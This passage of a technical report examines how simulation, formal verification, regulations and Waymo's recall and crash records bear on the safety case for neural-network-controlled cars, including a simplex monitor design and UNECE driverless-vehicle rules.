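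Waite and colleagues compare a sensor model's effects on the estimated state, the commands and the number of unsafe runs. They likewise argue against judging the model by differences between individual pixels or rays. Official procedures also rely on physical comparisons. According to the 2026 review, engineers should make such comparisons under United Nations guidelines and justify extending the results to other conditions. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. However, its virtual tests may assume perfect perception, and the simulator failed on perception in both the racing-car and indoor-track studies.

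Paired drives can also make an imperfect simulator useful. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, estimate the average real result from n drives that have both a real result F and a simulated result G, plus k drives with only a simulated result:

estimate = average of (F − b·G) over the n pairs + average of b·G over the k simulated drives

The pairs correct for the simulator's bias, so the estimate remains accurate even if the simulator is consistently wrong. The number b is chosen to minimise the variance, which is then

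(1/n) · ( 1 − ρ² · k/(k + n) ) · Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results.

Luo and colleagues combined real and simulated drives through intersections to estimate the average distance to the nearest other vehicle. They paired 138 real drives with a simulator's reconstructions of them, and added 781 further simulated drives. The real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995, and using the simulator reduced the variance of the estimate by 83%. Matching this with real drives alone would have required 807 of them. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulator reduced the variance by less than 1%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) also combines a few real runs with many simulated ones, and aims for confidence intervals that are valid for any number of real runs.

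Both methods estimate averages. Luo and colleagues leave tail measures such as CVaR to future work. They also note that their method assumes drives sampled from normal operation, whereas test fleets often seek out difficult situations. Rare failures are even harder to assess. If a car fails once in 10,000 drives, 138 pairs will almost certainly contain no real failure, so they cannot show whether the car fails in the same situations in the simulator as on the road.

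## What verification contributes to the case for a road vehicle's safety

A road authority has to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough, but a proof applies only to a model. Inferring that the vehicle is safe enough because its controller passed verification requires five premises. The specification must capture the harms that matter, and the model or the distribution of test scenarios must represent the conditions the vehicle will meet on the road. Other road users must behave as assumed. The verified network must be the one that drives the car, and the rest of the vehicle must work.

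US manufacturers have to describe safety defects in public filings, and those from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, include examples of these premises failing. The faults arose in a complete driving system rather than a small verified controller, but a proof about any part of such a system would rest on the same premises.

### The specification captures the harms

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, lists this as the first known case of the defect and reports that the defect led to 12 citations and no collisions. All of these drives would have satisfied a specification that forbids only collisions.

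Waymo designed the software to wait for school buses and also to avoid blocking them. These rules conflicted, and the car sometimes moved off because the software had classified it as blocking the bus.

Engineers can add the missing requirement, but it is easy to get wrong. Suppose they require that once the car has stopped for a school bus, its speed stays at zero until the stop arm retracts. A car that slows to 5 mph without stopping, as the first one apparently did, would still meet this requirement.

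One advantage of formal specifications is that they accumulate. Once engineers have written a requirement down, they can check every later controller against it, and outsiders can criticise it. Ranking the rules, as rulebook methods do, would also have forced someone to decide in advance whether waiting for a school bus outranks keeping out of its way. But the specifications cover only harms that somebody has foreseen or observed.

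### The model covers the road

The bicycle model leaves out tyre slip, so it does not describe a car in deep standing water. In May 2026, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Neither a proof based on dry-road equations nor sampling from a simulator without floods covers a flooded road.

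Roadworks are a more common gap. Li and colleagues tested their eight autopilots under conditions they call nominal, in which everyone obeys the traffic rules and the roads have clear markings and no temporary construction sites. They say other conditions need special techniques, such as injecting faults.

Developers can respond by limiting the vehicle to an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds they designed it for. The evidence then has to cover only that domain. This works if the car or its operator notices when the car is about to leave the domain. On six occasions in April 2026, Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

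### Other road users behave as assumed

Suppose a car follows another at 20 m/s, takes half a second to react and can brake at 8 m/s². If the lead car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², a gap of 3 m is enough to avoid a collision. If the lead car can also brake at 8 m/s², the gap has to be 10 m. If it can hit a barrier and stop dead, the gap has to be 35 m. Even a correct proof that a 3 m gap is safe does not apply when the lead car brakes at 8 m/s².

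The safest assumption is that other road users may do anything physically possible. Fan and colleagues point out that conservative assumptions overestimate risk and make the car drive too cautiously. Other cars will also keep cutting in ahead of a car that always leaves a 35 m gap in city traffic. Engineers therefore choose a limit on other drivers' behavior that will rarely be exceeded, and the proof then depends on a statistical claim about traffic.

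Some assumptions about people have no obvious numerical limit. In May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection because a police officer directing traffic by hand had signalled it to, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Something then briefly hid the officer from view, and the car was involved in a collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and the order still applied. To verify that a car would do the same, engineers would have to model how long an instruction lasts once the person who gave it is out of sight.

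### The verified network is the one in the car

The school-bus fault appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, although the features that keep the car from blocking buses were older. The release changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior, and the new predictions caused the old features to misclassify the car as being in the way. A proof about those features would have remained mathematically valid, but its assumptions about their inputs might no longer have held.

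Developers can repeat the proof for every release, which takes seconds for the cruise control network described earlier but would take another 24,600 hours of computing for the racing car with LiDAR faults. Where proofs are too slow, engineers use regression tests, which compare the new version with the old one. Song and colleagues describe CoCoMagic, a tool that searches for scenarios in which only one of two versions of a driving system breaks a rule. Practitioners at the car company they worked with thought the tool could support the company's regression testing.

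A repair is also an update, and it may not work. Waymo validated its fix for the school-bus violations and installed it on all affected cars by 17 November 2025. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the fix had failed, because most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it was in place.

Numerical precision is a smaller problem and easier to solve. Verification tools usually analyse a network with precise weights, while a car's computer may store numbers in 8 bits to save time and power. In the earlier barrier example, a car 30 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s has to brake at 6 m/s² or harder. If the verified network commands 6.01 m/s² but the car's computer can represent only 256 evenly spaced accelerations between −8 and 8 m/s², the computer rounds the command to 5.99 m/s², which no longer satisfies the condition. Rounding inside the network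 can add further error. Engineers can verify the rounded network itself, or treat the rounding as a disturbance and require a margin larger than the error it causes.

### The rest of the vehicle works

The same barrier proof assumes brakes that can slow the car by 8 m/s². If half the braking system fails and only 4 m/s² is left, the stopping distance at 20 m/s rises from 25 m to 50 m. A car travelling at that speed 30 m from the obstacle meets the proof's safety condition but hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h, even though the controller behaves as verified.

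Li and colleagues exclude brake failures, flat tyres and malicious attacks from nominal operation. Car makers have long experience with such faults, and the standard ISO 26262 covers failures of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers can also repeat the proof for weaker brakes and have the car keep a greater distance whenever it detects a fault. Failures that affect many cars at once are harder to deal with. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions robotaxis shutting down during a power outage in San Francisco.

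### How much evidence the premises need

If the proof is correct, harm can occur only when at least one of the five premises fails, so the rate of harm is at most the sum of their failure rates.

A proof does not reduce the total amount of evidence needed if all of it has to come from test drives. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) says that matching the average human driver in Germany would mean fewer than one accident per 100,000 hours. If engineers divide this rate equally among a proof's five premises, each premise may fail at most twice in a million hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 1.5 million hours without a failure of that premise, while showing the overall accident rate directly takes only 300,000 accident-free hours.

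Engineers can collect much of the evidence without putting an autonomous car on the road. For example, they can measure how hard other cars brake by recording ordinary human traffic. Popov and colleagues use recorded human driving to estimate how often hazards occur and how long they last. They separately estimate how often the perception system overlooks a hazard or detects it late, then combine the two sets of estimates in a model to get an accident rate. They can then see which component contributes most to the risk in different conditions, such as at intersections or at speeds above 15 m/s.

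Adding up the failure rates also overestimates the risk, because a failed premise often does no harm. The model of Popov and colleagues includes hazards that the car overlooks but that resolve themselves, for example when the vehicle ahead speeds up again.

### Thousands of parameters against billions

Even when all five premises hold, nobody can yet produce the proof for the networks that drive the most capable cars. The cruise control network in the 2026 closed-loop competition has about 1,800 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The competition limits networks to 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs, which keeps even the largest below 300,000 parameters.

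SimLingo, the 2025 driving model from the Fail2Drive tests, has about one billion parameters. Alpamayo 1, an open driving model that NVIDIA released in January 2026, has about ten billion. Alpamayo 1 therefore has over five million times as many parameters as the cruise control network and at least 30,000 times as many as any network in the competition.

Parameter counts overstate the gap between verified networks and driving models, because tools can handle much larger networks when they analyse a single pass instead of a closed loop. But the counts also understate it, because a driving model receives video from several cameras instead of 12 numbers, which brings back the problem of modelling a camera.

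### A small monitor around a large network

The main reply to the problem of scale is to leave the large network unverified and verify something small that can overrule it. This design, which control engineers call a simplex architecture, works as follows at each control step:

1. The large network proposes a command.
2. A monitor computes where the car could be if it carries out this command for one step and then performs a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop.
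3. The monitor also computes where every other road user could be during that time.
4. If none of these regions overlap, the car carries out the command. Otherwise, it performs the fallback manoeuvre that the monitor checked one step earlier.

For example, a car that can brake at up to 8 m/s² is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 28 m away, with a control step of 0.1 seconds. The network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s². After one step, the obstacle would be 26.0 m away and the stopping distance would be 25.5 m, so the monitor allows the command. The network then outputs the same command. After this second step, the obstacle would be 24.0 m away and the stopping distance would be 26.0 m, so the monitor rejects the command and the car brakes, stopping half a metre from the obstacle.

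If the first step is safe, every later step is safe too, because the car always has a checked way to stop. This holds for any network, even one with ten billion parameters or one that chooses its commands at random, so engineers have to verify only the monitor and the fallback manoeuvre.

The monitor has to finish within a fraction of a second, and according to Fan and colleagues, precise reachability analysis is still too slow for this in complex traffic. Their check uses six state variables for each vehicle and allows other vehicles any command within preset limits. To save time, it describes each set of reachable states with tens of numbers instead of about 100,000, and a trained neural network computes the next set from the current one. This is faster, but a network trained on examples may return a set that is too small, so the check is a good estimate rather than a proof unless someone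 also verifies the network.

A monitor also leaves most of the premises unproved. It can only check objects that the perception system detects, so a worker whom the cameras miss is left out of its calculation. It relies on the same assumed limits for other drivers. The fallback may itself be dangerous, because stopping abruptly on a freeway risks a rear-end collision and stopping on a railway crossing is worse. In Waymo's school-bus cases, a monitor that checks only for collisions would probably have let the car proceed, since the road ahead was presumably clear. Popov and colleagues note that several such safety concepts exist and that none guarantees freedom from accidents.

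The design moves the proof from a component where it is impossible to one where it may be feasible. It protects best against simple physical dangers, such as driving too fast to stop, and least against errors in interpreting a scene.

### What developers rely on

Song and colleagues asked four practitioners at a car company to list open questions about testing driving systems, and had five practitioners rate the resulting 12 questions from 1 to 5. The highest ratings, 4.4 each, went to how end-to-end networks change testing and how to argue that testing them is complete. The credibility of simulations came next, at 4.2, and how to reuse safety evidence after updates was rated 3.8. None of the 12 questions mentions mathematical proof, but ratings from five people at one company are weak evidence about the industry.

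Developers combine their test results in a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. Three standards guide its content. UL 4600 lists what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing in the system is broken, for example when glare blinds a working camera. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles.

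None of these standards requires a closed-loop proof for using a neural network controller. Formal proof has its clearest place in the older ISO 26262, which recommends but does not require formal verification of individual software units at its two highest integrity levels. That recommendation suits a small monitor much better than a network with billions of parameters.

### What regulators ask for

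On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The first of the two texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, binds no one until countries turn it into domestic law. The second, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July 2026 that this regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it was not yet in force at the start of December.

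Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said that the texts rely more on management systems, safety cases and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management and that their virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing as kinds of validation, but not formal proof. A manufacturer could still include a formal proof as evidence in its safety case.

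Two regulatory requirements relate to the premises above. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and it may not rely on software that modifies itself by learning while it drives. The first requirement sets a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk, but does not specify how to measure it. Under the second, the network on the road can change only through a release, which the developer can check beforehand.

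The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Their preamble calls for documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant traffic scenarios and throughout its lifetime, and for criteria to assess results from virtual tests. A UN regulation for systems that only assist a driver keeps the driver responsible at all times and combines physical tests with credibility checks on simulation. Both texts are on EUR-Lex.

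In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft global regulation to help form the US position. By October it was considering guidance with chapters on safety cases, work zones, and verification and validation, according to a list published by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). States can also restrict vehicles on their roads, and California did so in November.

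### Waymo's road record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around five US cities. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
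| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The reduction varies widely by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles, while human drivers would have had about 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes instead of 169, and these make up about half of the injury crashes it still has.

The human rate includes a correction for injury crashes not reported to the police, which Waymo estimates are 32% of the total. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and there would still be a reduction of about 74%.

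An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a similar effect over about 50 million miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

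The comparison has limits that more miles would not remove. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the human average includes distracted and impaired drivers. In the IIHS study, half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and low speeds make crashes less severe. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the 82% does not show how well the cars drive there.

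### The freeway restriction

Waymo's freeway problems continued after a recall. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped driving on freeways, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

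*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, and that another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. According to TecnoAndroid, Waymo later reported 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury.

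Waymo's count of injury crashes includes none of these 11 incidents. The department restricted the cars because workers in those lanes could have been hurt. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that dashboards of aggregate figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

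### Crash rates and proofs as evidence

Crash rates test all five premises at once, because they count crashes whatever the cause, including overlooked pedestrians, other people's mistakes and worn brakes. They also capture harms that no specification mentions, as long as those harms end in a crash. Waymo's figures are therefore far better evidence about injuries on city streets than any existing proof about a neural network controller.

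Crash rates become available late and average over many software versions. Waymo's total mileage grew by about 50 million miles between its last two reports. At its current rate, that distance produces about 34 injury crashes, so a release that doubled them would soon be noticeable. But the same distance produces only about 0.6 crashes with serious injuries, so a release that doubled those would cause about one, too few to distinguish from chance.

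A proof can cover a particular software version before it carries passengers, and it covers every permitted state, however rare. Waymo's recall report on the construction zones gives two possible causes, and a proof would help with only one. In some cases, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Engineers could specify that the car never crosses a line of cones it has detected, and a small monitor could enforce that rule on every command. In other cases, the car failed to recognise the construction zone, so the monitor would have had no cones to check.
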